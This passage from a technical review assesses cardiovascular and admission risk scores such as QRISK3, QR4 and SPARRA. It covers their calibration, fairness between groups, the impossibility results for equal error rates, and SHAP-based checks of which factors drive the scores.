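Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, introduced QR4 as a successor to QRISK3. They fitted it to the records of 10 million adults aged 18 to 84 in England. QR4 uses two Cox regressions, one for cardiovascular events and one for other deaths, and combines them as in the 20.7% calculation above. It adds seven predictors for both sexes, including chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), learning disability and four cancers. For women, it also adds pre-eclampsia and postnatal depression.

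The developers tested QR4 on 3.2 million patients in other English practices and 3.5 million in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland:

| | Women, QRISK3 | Women, QR4 | Men, QRISK3 | Men, QR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-statistic, England | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.848 | 0.849 |
| C-statistic, other nations | 0.831 | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Calibration slope, England | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Calibration slope, other nations | 1.68 | 1.21 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

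The gain in ranking is tiny. The calibration results for England are hard to reconcile. QRISK3 has almost perfect slopes and QR4's predictions appear too spread out, yet Hippisley-Cox and colleagues conclude from their calibration plots that QR4 was well calibrated in England and that QRISK3 overpredicted at higher risks. The average age was only 39, so QRISK3's slopes may mostly reflect people at low risk and hide overprediction among the few at high risk. That would not explain QR4's slopes, which Hippisley-Cox and colleagues do not discuss.

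Both models have worse calibration slopes outside England. The researchers had no linked hospital or death records there, and they attribute the worse slopes to the events missed as a result.

Replacing QRISK3 with QR4 would change the treatment category of 84,700 people (2.6%) in the English test data, moving 81,146 below the 10% threshold and 3,554 above it. The researchers also refitted a model to the new data with QRISK3's predictors and no allowance for deaths from other causes. QR4 and that model put only 16,859 people (0.52%) in different categories. Most of the difference between QR4 and QRISK3 therefore seems to come from the more recent data rather than from the new predictors or the allowance for other deaths.

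There is little evidence on calibration within groups. The article states that QR4 reduces overprediction in older people, but it cites earlier research for this claim and gives no calibration results by age. It lists calibration slopes for each ethnic group in England but discusses only how well QR4 ranks people by risk, with C-statistics ranging from 0.825 in Caribbean men to 0.923 in Chinese men.

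No outside team appears to have tested QR4's calibration by age. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues planned to release the software to researchers under an academic licence, but in January 2026 Liu and colleagues reported that the code was unavailable and that UK guidelines had not adopted the score. NICE's advice on risk tools predates QR4 by almost a year. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues reported in STRATIFY-CVD that neither QRISK3 nor QR4 was in routine use, because GP systems do not routinely record some of the predictors.

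The STRATIFY-CVD study also found that QRISK2, the older score, overestimated risk at every age. This is weaker evidence of a fault in QRISK2 than it seems, because the study counted only cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions for heart attack or stroke, while QRISK2 predicts a wider range of cardiovascular disease and should give higher figures.

### Why performance fell in London

Liu and colleagues compared machine-learning models with ordinary Cox regression, using records of 469,496 patients aged 40 to 85 in England. They set aside all the London practices as a test of how the models would perform in a more diverse population. About 65% of the London records belonged to white patients, compared with 94% elsewhere. The table gives the AUROC, the equivalent of the C-statistic for yes-or-no outcomes, for models using QRISK3's predictors:

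| Model | Men, elsewhere | Men, London | Women, elsewhere | Women, London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 0.721 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.766 |
| Random survival forest | 0.732 | 0.704 | 0.771 | 0.730 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.749 | 0.740 |
| XGBoost | 0.732 | 0.708 | 0.765 | 0.739 |
| DeepSurv | 0.727 | 0.716 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| DeepHit | 0.729 | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.766 |

The random survival forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was the best model outside London but ranked among the worst in London. Liu and colleagues attribute the worse ranking to the different mix of ethnic groups.

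The Cox results count against this explanation. Cox regression used the same predictors in the same Londoners, so its performance should also have fallen if they were harder to rank, but it did not. Ethnic mix could still be responsible if the forest had learned unreliable patterns from the few minority patients in its training data, but the study reports no results by ethnic group that would show this.

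Another possible explanation is that the training and test data included records from the same patients. Patients could enter the study several times, five years apart, and the 469,496 patients supplied 849,651 usable records. Outside London, the researchers divided records at random, without keeping each patient's records together. A model could therefore be trained on one record of a patient and tested on another, often with the same heart attack as the outcome. Flexible models such as forests are good at memorising individual cases, so this overlap would inflate their test results more than those of Cox regression. None of the London patients were in the training data, so forests would not have this advantage there.

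London's patients also lived in much more deprived areas, had more type 2 diabetes and had fewer recorded events. To test the ethnic explanation, the researchers could measure the forest's performance among white Londoners alone. If it fell just as far for them, ethnic mix could not be the main cause. They could also repeat the split outside London by patient or by practice and see how much of the gap remained.

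The article is inconsistent about calibration in London. The results section reports that the models underestimated risks above 20%, with the forest's curve below the diagonal. On a standard plot, a curve below the diagonal means overestimation, and the discussion section also describes scores as overestimating risk in older people. A developer could not tell whether to raise or lower the predictions.

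The article's summary data give a clearer picture for QRISK3. Dividing the share of records with an event by the average score gives these rough O/E ratios:

| | Average QRISK3 score | Records with an event | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, elsewhere | 8.86% | 9.97% | 1.13 |
| Men, London | 8.85% | 8.47% | 0.96 |
| Women, elsewhere | 6.35% | 5.97% | 0.94 |
| Women, London | 6.95% | 5.16% | 0.74 |

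Londoners had fewer recorded events for their QRISK3 scores than patients elsewhere, and the gap was larger in women. QRISK3 may overestimate risk in London, or London records may be missing more events, since the study counted only events that GPs had coded. The outcome also included heart failure and other conditions that QRISK3 does not predict, so the differences between places are more informative than the ratios themselves.

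### Treatment that starts after the score

Statins can also make a correct model look wrong. Suppose two groups each have a 20% risk without treatment, and the model predicts this correctly. Half the patients in group A and a fifth in group B start a statin straight away, which prevents a quarter of the events they would have had. The observed risk is then 17.5% in group A and 19% in group B, so the model appears to overpredict risk in both groups, and by more in group A.

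| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 20% | 20% |
| Share starting a statin | 50% | 20% |
| Observed risk | 17.5% | 19% |
| O/E | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Treatment alone makes the model appear to overpredict more in group A. If a developer lowered group A's predictions to correct for this, fewer future patients in that group would be offered statins because earlier patients had been treated well.

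Livingstone and colleagues ended follow-up when a patient started a statin, so CRISK aims to predict risk without one. This works only if patients who start a statin have the same underlying risk as patients with similar records who do not. But doctors may prescribe statins to the patients who worry them most, for reasons not in the record, which would leave the remaining patients with a lower risk than the group as a whole.

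Hippisley-Cox and colleagues kept following patients after they were prescribed a statin. QR4 therefore predicts risk under the treatment patterns of 2010 to 2021, which may be one reason its predictions are lower than QRISK3's. For a patient deciding whether to take a statin, the risk without one is more useful.

An auditor can start by reporting the share of each group who began treatment during follow-up. If the shares are similar, treatment is unlikely to explain a gap in calibration. If they differ, the auditor can end follow-up at the first prescription and give extra weight to the untreated patients who most resemble the treated ones. For example, if 40% of patients with similar records remain untreated, each of them counts as 2.5 patients. The method depends on the record containing the doctors' reasons for prescribing.

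### Recalibrating for one group

Recalibration corrects a model's predictions without rebuilding it. The developer estimates the intercept and slope in one group and applies them to every prediction in that group:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

In the first example, with an intercept of −0.90 and a slope of 0.44, this correction changes predictions of 5% and 25% to the correct 10% and 20%. If only the average is wrong, the developer can keep the slope at 1 and adjust the intercept. Wang and colleagues used a similar method where STRATIFY-CVD's predictions did not match the development data. They fitted the correction to pseudo-values to account for competing deaths.

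Recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients within a group in the same order of risk, but it can change who passes the threshold. In the older group, where the average prediction is 25.9% and the true average is 20.7%, adjusting the intercept lowers a 12% prediction to about 9%, so that patient no longer qualifies for a statin offer.

This adjustment treats everyone in the age band alike, although a fit 80-year-old is much less likely to die of something else than one with advanced cancer. Correcting the average therefore makes the fit person's predicted risk too low and leaves the ill person's too high. CRISK-CCI is better here because it uses each person's other illnesses to adjust their risk.

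Recalibration also needs enough events. In a group with only 50 events, an O/E ratio of 0.8 could easily be due to chance, and correcting for it might make the predictions worse. Liu and colleagues recommend recalibrating for minority ethnic groups, but a developer would first need to know how many events each group had and whether the model overpredicted or underpredicted its risk. The developer should then test the correction on patients whose records did not contribute to it.

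## Missed cases and false alarms at a treatment threshold

As the first section's example showed, a recalibrated model can still miss a far larger share of heart attacks in one group than in another. The size of the gap depends on how each group's risks are spread around the threshold.

### Unequal errors from a perfectly calibrated score

Suppose a score predicts everyone's risk correctly and a practice offers treatment to anyone whose risk is 10% or more. The younger group has 900 people with a 2% risk and 100 with a 20% risk. The older group has 200 people with an 8% risk and 800 with a 20% risk.

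| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the threshold, had the outcome | 20 | 160 |
| At or above the threshold, did not | 80 | 640 |
| Below the threshold, had the outcome | 18 | 16 |
| Below the threshold, did not | 882 | 184 |
| **False negative rate** | 18 of 38 (47%) | 16 of 176 (9%) |
| **False omission rate** | 18 of 900 (2%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| **False positive rate** | 80 of 962 (8%) | 640 of 824 (78%) |
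| **False discovery rate** | 80 of 100 (80%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |

Younger people fare worse on the false negative rate, because the score misses almost half of their events. However, older people fare worse on the false omission rate. Those not offered treatment have an 8% chance of an event, four times the chance for younger people not offered it. Older people also receive more unnecessary offers. Among people who would have stayed well without treatment, 78% of the older group are offered it, compared with 8% of the younger group.

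Roy and colleagues' audit tool summarises such gaps as the "equalized odds difference", the larger of the gap in sensitivity and the gap in the false positive rate. Here it would be 69 percentage points, even though the score has no calibration error. The tool also reports calibration, and Roy and colleagues do not claim to satisfy every criterion at once.

If a score is well calibrated, the error rates follow from its predictions:

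- expected false omission rate = average predicted risk of people below the threshold
- expected false discovery rate = 100% minus the average predicted risk of people at or above it
- expected false negative rate = sum of predicted risks below the threshold / sum of all predicted risks

In the younger group, the last of these is 18 / (18 + 20), or 47%. An auditor can calculate the expected rates for each group and compare them with the observed rates. If they match, the rates differ between groups because the groups have a different mix of predicted risks. If more people below the threshold have events than expected, the model is underestimating risk in that group, and recalibration may help.

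Separate thresholds could equalise the false negative rates in this example, but both ways of doing so have serious drawbacks. Lowering the younger group's rate to 9% would mean treating about 727 of the 900 people at 2% risk, about 15 of whom would have an event. Raising the older group's rate to 47% would mean no longer offering treatment to 337 people at 20% risk, about 67 of whom would have an event. No choice of thresholds could equalise the false omission rates, because the average risk of people below the threshold cannot exceed 3.8% in the younger group or fall below 8% in the older group.

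### What the impossibility results rule out

The conflict also arises with numbers other than these, and two theoretical results explain why. Both grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, an American score for the chance that a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

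Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be true, because the quantities are tied together by arithmetic:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the share of the group who have the outcome. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which equals 100% minus the false discovery rate. If two groups have the same PPV but a different p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the score makes no false positives or finds no cases. In the COMPAS data, where the outcome is reoffending, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

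In the worked example, PPV is 20% in both groups, so the formula's middle term is 4 in both, but p is 3.8% in the younger group and 17.6% in the older one. The formula gives false positive rates of 8% and 78%, which match the example.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without a threshold. They considered three conditions:

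- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have the same rate of the outcome or the score predicts perfectly. The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the predicted risks add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Let y be the average score of those people and x the average score of everyone else. Then:

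(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, so x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. For the younger group, x is 0.04 × (1 − y), and for the older group it is 0.21 × (1 − y). Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, so everyone who will have an event must get a score of 100% and everyone else 0%. In the example, people who have an event score 11% on average in the younger group and 19% in the older one, while people who don't have an event average 3% and 17%.

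Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' outcome rates are nearly equal. The result applies to any way of assigning risks, so replacing the model with doctors' judgement would not avoid this limit.

A calibrated score can have equal error rates in two groups at a particular threshold, and neither theorem rules this out. For example, a score might flag 260 people with an average risk of 31% in a group of 1,000 with 100 events, and 320 people with an average risk of 50% in another group of 1,000 with 200 events. The false negative and false positive rates are then 20% in both groups, and the score can be calibrated in both. Only the PPV differs, as Chouldechova's formula requires. The error rates match because of how the risks happen to be distributed on either side of the threshold, and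 they would probably differ at another threshold. Still, an auditor who finds a large gap cannot explain it just by citing the theorems.

### The SPARRA audit

Thoma and colleagues tested for these gaps in national records in their audit of SPARRA, published in December 2024. They used version 3 scores from 1 May 2016 for 4.3 million people and compared groups defined by age, sex, deprivation, ethnicity, urban or rural residence, and island or mainland residence. SPARRA has no official threshold, so they calculated the error rates at every cut-off from 1% to 99%.

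The audit counted death within the year as an event, along with emergency admission. When SPARRA's developers fitted version 3, they excluded people who died, so the audit tested the score on a slightly different outcome from the one it was built to predict. An older person who died at home with a low score counts as a missed case, which probably adds to the errors among over-65s.

The table leaves out ethnicity because so many of the records for it are missing or doubtful.

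| Groups compared | AUROC | Higher false omission rate | Higher false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over / 25 and under | 0.76 / 0.71 | 65 and over | 25 and under |
| Men / women | 0.77 / 0.78 | Men, very slightly | Women, slightly, at low cut-offs |
| Most / least deprived fifth | 0.77 / 0.77 | Most deprived | Least deprived |
| Urban / rural | 0.78 / 0.76 | Urban | Rural |
| Mainland / island | 0.77 / 0.78 | Mainland | Island |

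The gaps between groups vary greatly in size. In the charts in Thoma and colleagues' preprint, false omission rates differ between the two age groups by more than ten percentage points at some cut-offs. The difference between urban and rural residents never rises much above one point, and the difference between men and women is smaller still. With millions of patients, even a trivial gap has a narrow confidence interval.

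Thoma and colleagues call the false omission rate a "false negative rate", which could mislead a GP. A GP who reads that over-65s have higher false negative rates could conclude that SPARRA misses a larger share of older people's admissions. It probably misses a smaller share, because older people have much higher scores and so fewer of their admissions should fall below any given cut-off, as in the worked example. The researchers chose the false omission rate because it describes the patients SPARRA scores as low risk, whom a GP has to decide whether to leave alone.

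The researchers judged SPARRA's calibration by eye, from curves that divided the scores into ten bands. Calibration was good in most groups, but the results for ethnicity were doubtful. SPARRA may overestimate risk in people aged 25 and under, although the estimate was very uncertain.

Good calibration explains most of the pattern by age and deprivation. Older people and people in deprived areas have higher scores, so those below a cut-off tend to be closer to it, which raises the false omission rate. Those above the cut-off tend to be further from it, which lowers the false discovery rate.

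This explanation works less well for differences by place. Urban and rural residents had similar score distributions, as did mainlanders and islanders. If two groups have the same scores but one has more missed cases and fewer false alarms, its members must have more events at a given score. The audit therefore suggests a small calibration difference by place, which a reader could easily miss when inspecting ten-band curves.

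#### The counterfactual comparisons

Thoma and colleagues also investigated why some groups have higher scores than others. For each person in one group, they picked a random person from the other group with the same hospital and prescription history and recorded that person's score. They then compared the distribution of these scores with the first group's actual distribution. Any remaining difference has to come from age, sex or deprivation, either because the groups differ in these or because the score uses them directly.

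The gap between the age groups shrank, so older people's longer medical histories account for much of it. The gap between white and non-white people almost disappeared. The deprivation gap shrank somewhat but remained. Neither age nor sex could explain the remaining gap, because people in the most deprived areas were younger on average (40 years against 44) and the sex mix was nearly the same. The researchers concluded that SPARRA's direct use of deprivation raises these people's scores.

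The term "counterfactual" overstates what the method does, because it does not estimate what would happen to a patient who moved to a richer area. The method also treats differences in hospital use as a legitimate reason for different scores, so it can hide a disadvantage such as difficulty getting appointments, as other adjusted comparisons can.

#### The admissions that SPARRA misses

To see which illnesses the score misses, the researchers identified everyone with a score below 10% who had an emergency admission or died. They compared the causes in this group with the causes of all admissions and deaths.

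External causes, which include accidents, assaults, self-harm and complications of treatment, were the most common overall. They made up an even larger share of missed cases among men, under-25s and people in the most deprived areas, but the excess was much smaller among women. Digestive illness was also over-represented among missed cases, while respiratory illness was under-represented, especially in over-65s.

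Circulatory disease, which includes heart attacks and strokes, was under-represented among missed cases in the whole population but over-represented among missed cases in people over 65. A low SPARRA score is therefore less reassuring about heart disease than about lung disease in a 70-year-old. This may be because a first heart attack or stroke can happen to someone with almost no hospital history, and SPARRA does not use blood pressure or cholesterol readings from general practice.

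These figures are shares of all missed cases. If a model becomes better at predicting respiratory admissions, every other cause will make up a larger share, even if the number missed for those causes stays the same. To find how often the score misses digestive illness in a group, an auditor should divide the missed digestive admissions by all digestive admissions in that group.

### QRISK3, QDiabetes and QStroke in UK Biobank

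*Algorithmic Fairness of QPrediction Cardiometabolic Risk Prediction Models* (2025) tested QRISK3 and two related ten-year scores, QDiabetes for type 2 diabetes and QStroke for stroke. The data came from UK Biobank's roughly 502,000 volunteers. After exclusions specific to each model, 405,855 people remained for QRISK3, 458,700 for QDiabetes and 490,471 for QStroke.

The researchers calculated error rates in each group and said a model had "prediction parity" if the groups' rates were within a preset margin of each other. The models failed this test by ethnicity, education, household income and area deprivation, on both the false negative rate and the true negative rate (100% minus the false positive rate). They passed by immigration status, where the differences were small. QDiabetes showed similar trends to QRISK3 except by ethnicity, where they were reversed.

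All three models overpredicted risk, as expected in UK Biobank, whose volunteers are healthier than the general population. Overprediction puts more people above a treatment threshold, which reduces missed cases and increases false alarms. Error rates in an ordinary practice would therefore be different, and the gaps between groups might be too.

A failed parity test does not show why error rates differ between groups. An ethnic group can have low cardiovascular scores, perhaps because its members are younger, and high diabetes scores because diabetes is more common among them. Its false negative rate would then be high for QRISK3 and low for QDiabetes even if both models were accurate. The researchers suggest that including ethnicity and deprivation in the models may have made calibration more consistent between groups. They also worry that counting social conditions as part of one patient's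 risk can shift responsibility for those conditions onto the patient.

A University of Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and enhancing cardiovascular disease risk prediction with algorithmic fairness*, also examined QRISK3 in UK Biobank but reached a different conclusion, finding that existing clinical models, including QRISK3, performed equitably across deprivation groups. Different metrics or margins could explain the disagreement, since whether a model passes a parity test depends on how large a gap the test allows. The thesis also found that the models notably underpredicted risk for South Asian participants. This is consistent with the overprediction in the cohort as a whole, because predictions can be too low for one group even when they are too high on average.

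### Should error rates be equal?

Thoma and colleagues argue that developers generally should not change SPARRA to remove the gaps between groups. Developers would have to fit the model to something other than accuracy across the population, so it would predict admissions less well. Thoma and colleagues see "no obvious advantage to population well-being" in equal error rates.

Their appendix includes a supporting proof. Suppose a GP can review a fixed number of patients and wants to find as many future admissions as possible. If the score is calibrated in every group, the GP should review everyone above a single cut-off, regardless of group. Any other selection of the same size replaces someone above the cut-off with someone below it, and so finds fewer admissions on average.

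In the worked example, the practice has 900 places and, with a single threshold, reaches 180 of the 214 people who will have an event. To equalise the false negative rates without adding places, it would have to replace 230 older patients at 20% risk with 230 younger patients at 2%. Both rates would then be 35%, but the practice would reach only 139 of the 214.

Another objection is that error rates depend on patients whose treatment is not in doubt. If the 800 higher-risk people in the older group had a 40% risk instead of 20%, the false negative rate would fall from 9% to 5%, although the same people would be offered treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this problem "infra-marginality". They argue that decision-makers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people at similar risk alike. Equalising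 error rates often means treating some low-risk people as high-risk and some high-risk people as low-risk, which can harm the group the policy was meant to protect.

The case for parity starts with the people who will have a heart attack. In the worked example, a younger person in this group has a 47% chance of not being offered treatment, and an older person has a 9% chance. Kleinberg and colleagues, who do not take sides, describe the principle that among people with the same outcome, the chance of a mistake should not depend on their group. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) makes the related argument that when a model is wrong more often about one group, that group bears more of the harm.

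This is a weak argument for equal rates in the worked example, because nobody can tell in advance which 18 of the 900 younger people at 2% risk will have an event. It is much stronger when better information was available. A score that gave all 1,000 younger people their average risk of 3.8% would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would miss all 38 events and leave the 100 people at 20% risk untreated. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same criticism of calibration, using the example of a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank's risk estimates can be calibrated even though it shuts out creditworthy people from minority groups.

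In general practice, sparse records can have this effect without anyone intending it. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so selecting people by risk is likely to under-represent them. Suppose another group has the same true risks as the younger group, but its records identify only 50 of the 100 people at 20% risk. The model gives the other 950 people a risk of about 3%, which is correct on average, so a calibration check would not detect a problem. However, the false negative rate is 74%, compared with 47% in the younger group. Both groups have the same number of events, so the impossibility results do not justify the gap.

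Defenders of a single threshold can reply that a lower one would not solve this problem. The 50 high-risk people whom the model missed look the same in the records as the 900 low-risk people around them, so the practice would have to treat everyone or choose at random. Building equality into the model's training is not a promising alternative. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a comparison of such methods in healthcare by Pfohl and colleagues, who found that the methods typically did not improve performance or net benefit (a measure that weighs cases found against false alarms). With better information, the model would find the missing 50 people, which would make it more accurate and narrow the gap. The conflict between accuracy and equality that Thoma and colleagues describe therefore applies to a fixed set of records, and a health service can improve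 its records.

Their proof is also a limited guide to using SPARRA. It holds only if scores are calibrated in every group, which is doubtful for under-25s and unproven for ethnic groups, and if the only aim is to find as many admissions as possible. GPs have had other aims. For example, they once had an incentive to review patients with scores between 40 and 60 rather than those with the highest scores. A review also cannot prevent every admission that is correctly predicted. A GP can do little about a future road accident but may be able to prevent a flare-up of lung disease.

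Even Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that long-term effects not captured by a single decision, among other reasons, can sometimes justify different standards for different groups. When a service cannot treat everyone who would benefit, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose considering more generous thresholds for the worst-served group, although this would reduce the total benefit. This is a choice about how to share care, and a difference in error rates is not enough to justify it.

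The choice of metric is also unsettled. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) write in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* that the definition of fairness remains unclear. The later published review, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 different metrics in 42 studies. Neher and Wolfson (2026) say in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* that the choice should depend on the clinical use and the type of disparity, and they focus on calibration.

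Thoma and colleagues have the better argument against making equal error rates a target for a score that decides who is offered treatment, but gaps in those rates still need explaining. An auditor should first compare the observed error rates with those expected from the predictions, to separate miscalibration from differences in the groups' mix of risks. If the model is calibrated, the auditor should then check whether the lower-scoring group is really at lower risk or just has less information in its records. For QRISK3, the underprediction among South Asian participants is more urgent than the failed parity tests, because correcting it could lead to statins being offered to people whose true risk is already above 10%.

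## Whether the same factors drive the score at every age and in both sexes

Two patients can have the same predicted risk of 15% for different reasons. One patient's score may come almost entirely from age, and the other's from smoking and high blood pressure. C-statistics, calibration curves and error rates don't show this, because they only compare predictions with outcomes. An attribution method divides each patient's predicted risk among the items in the record. An auditor can use one to see whether a model relies on different factors in different groups, and to look for the cause of a gap between groups that appears in other measures.

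### How SHAP divides up a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), now a standard attribution method. SHAP divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs. It does this using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together.

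Suppose a model uses only age and smoking. Its average prediction is 5%, and it gives one patient a risk of 20%. Knowing only this patient's age would raise the expected prediction to 12%, and knowing only that the patient smokes would raise it to 8%. The credit each input gets depends on which one comes first:

| Order | Credit to age | Credit to smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then smoking | 7 points | 8 points |
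| Smoking, then age | 12 points | 3 points |
| **Average (the Shapley value)** | **9.5 points** | **5.5 points** |

The two averages add up to the 15 points between 5% and 20%. With more inputs, the formula averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the attribution for input i, and M is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Twenty inputs form about a million sets, so software usually estimates the result from a sample or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

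For a linear model with independent inputs, the shortcut is simple:

attribution = coefficient × (patient's value − reference average)

Regression scores usually add up their predictors' contributions on a logarithmic scale. If the coefficient for age is 0.08 per year and the population's average age is 46, an 80-year-old's age adds 0.08 × 34, or 2.72, compared with someone of average age. If the scale is the log odds, that multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 15.

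### Choosing the reference group

If the auditor instead compares the same 80-year-old with a group whose average age is 79, age contributes only 0.08, which multiplies the odds by 1.08. Age no longer dominates the explanation, even though the patient, the model and the predicted risk are unchanged.

Two explanations of the same risk score can differ and both be correct if they use different comparison groups. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets the usual SHAP values as explaining why a prediction differs from the average one. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, extend this to any reference group. An 80-year-old's risk is high compared with all adults mainly because of age, but it may be high compared with other people of about 80 because of blood pressure, and the second explanation is more useful to a GP.

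The choice of reference group can also reverse the sign of a factor's contribution. Being 60 adds 1.12 to the score when the reference group's average age is 46, but subtracts 1.52 when the average is 79. An auditor who used a different reference group for each age band and compared only the signs could wrongly conclude that being older raises the score in one band and lowers it in another.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the reference group to suit the question. To explain why men score higher than women on average, an auditor needs one reference group for both sexes. The differences between men's and women's average attributions for each factor then add up to the gap between their average scores. If each sex has its own reference group, every factor in a linear model has an average attribution of zero within each sex, so the analysis no longer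 shows the gap. Separate reference groups are better for explaining why one woman scores higher than another. The auditor should choose the reference group before seeing the results and report it with them.

### Correlated entries in the record

Entries in a health record are rarely independent, and versions of SHAP handle this differently. Merrick and Taly illustrate the difference with a toy model that decides whether a removals company should hire someone. The model uses only sex and recommends every man. Men make up 90% of the invented applicant pool and include all the good lifters.

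For a man who lifts well, the model's output is 1, and the average is 0.9. SHAP as originally defined splits the difference of 0.1 equally between sex and lifting, although the model never uses lifting. This happens because SHAP calculates the expected output from applicants who share the known values, and everyone who lifts well is a man. Merrick and Taly point out that this hides half of the model's reliance on sex.

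KernelSHAP, a common variant, fills in unknown values from all applicants and gives sex the full 0.1. But it does this by testing the model on combinations that may not exist in this applicant pool, such as a woman who lifts well. In a health record, the equivalent might be a man with a pregnancy code, for whom the model's output may mean little.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also found that versions of the method give very different results and can credit inputs that a model doesn't use. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) found that when inputs are strongly correlated, allowing for the correlation greatly changes the attributions. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses sex directly should therefore use a version that breaks the correlations, such as KernelSHAP. The original definition is better for showing how much information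 a patient's sex gives about the score, including through its correlation with other entries.

Correlated entries also make rankings unstable. If a record contains two codes for the same illness, a model may use either one or split the weight between them, and this can change when the developer refits the model. The illness may then seem to drop down the ranking even though it affects predictions as much as before. Summing the attributions of closely related entries before ranking reduces this problem.

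### A consistency check, step by step

To test whether the same factors drive a score in two age bands or both sexes, an auditor can work through these steps:

1. Fix the model, the reference group and the scale, and draw the same number of patients from each group.
2. Calculate every patient's attributions, and rank the factors in each group by the average size of their attributions, ignoring plus and minus signs.
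3. Compare the two rankings.
4. For each leading factor, compare the direction and size of its effect.
5. Resample the patients to see how much the results would differ by chance.

Whether a factor contributes more to the score in younger or older patients can depend on the scale used. Suppose smoking raises a younger patient's risk from 1% to 3% and an older patient's from 20% to 26%. Smoking contributes three times as much in the older patient when measured in percentage points (6 against 2), but about three times as much in the younger one when measured in log odds (1.1 against 0.3).

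Ignoring the signs in step 2 prevents a factor's positive and negative attributions from cancelling out. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) instead added up signed attributions, ranked the factors in each of five test samples and averaged the ranks. Averaging ranks across samples is sensible, but in a linear model a factor's signed attributions add up to zero when the patients are also the reference group, however important the factor is. The study also treats a factor as possibly unreliable if its direction varies between patients. In a subgroup audit, a change of direction may be a real difference between groups, so the auditor should investigate it before dismissing it.

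For step 3, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a factor's two ranks and n is the number of factors. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. In this invented example, ρ is 1 − 180/120, or −0.5:

| Factor | Rank at 40 to 54 | Rank at 75 to 84 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
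| Smoking | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Blood pressure | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Family history | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 5 | 1 | 16 |

In longer lists, ρ depends heavily on minor factors whose order hardly matters, so an auditor should also count how many factors appear in both top tens. Chance alone can make this count look high when a model has few predictors. Two random top tens share five factors on average if the model has 20 predictors, and fewer than two if it has 58.

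A factor's rank also depends on how common it is. Suppose a previous stroke has a coefficient of 0.5 at every age, and 6% of the reference group have had one. The attribution is then 0.47 for patients who have had a stroke and −0.03 for those who haven't. If 10% of the older group and 2% of the younger group have had a stroke, the average size of the attribution, ignoring its sign, is 0.074 in the older group and 0.039 in the younger. Stroke may therefore rank higher in the older group even though its coefficient is the same in both. Step 4 avoids this error by comparing the difference in attribution between patients with and without a stroke, which is 0.5 at both ages.

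For step 5, the auditor can pool the two groups, split the patients at random many times and repeat the comparison for each split. An overlap of six of the top ten factors between the real groups needs an explanation if random splits nearly always share nine or ten, but not if the sample is small and random splits often share only six. This procedure tests a fixed model, so the auditor also has to refit the model to resampled data to find out whether the rankings would hold if the model were rebuilt.

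### Three ways to study age bands

Researchers have compared age bands in three ways, but only one of the examples below comes from a risk model built on linked general-practice records.

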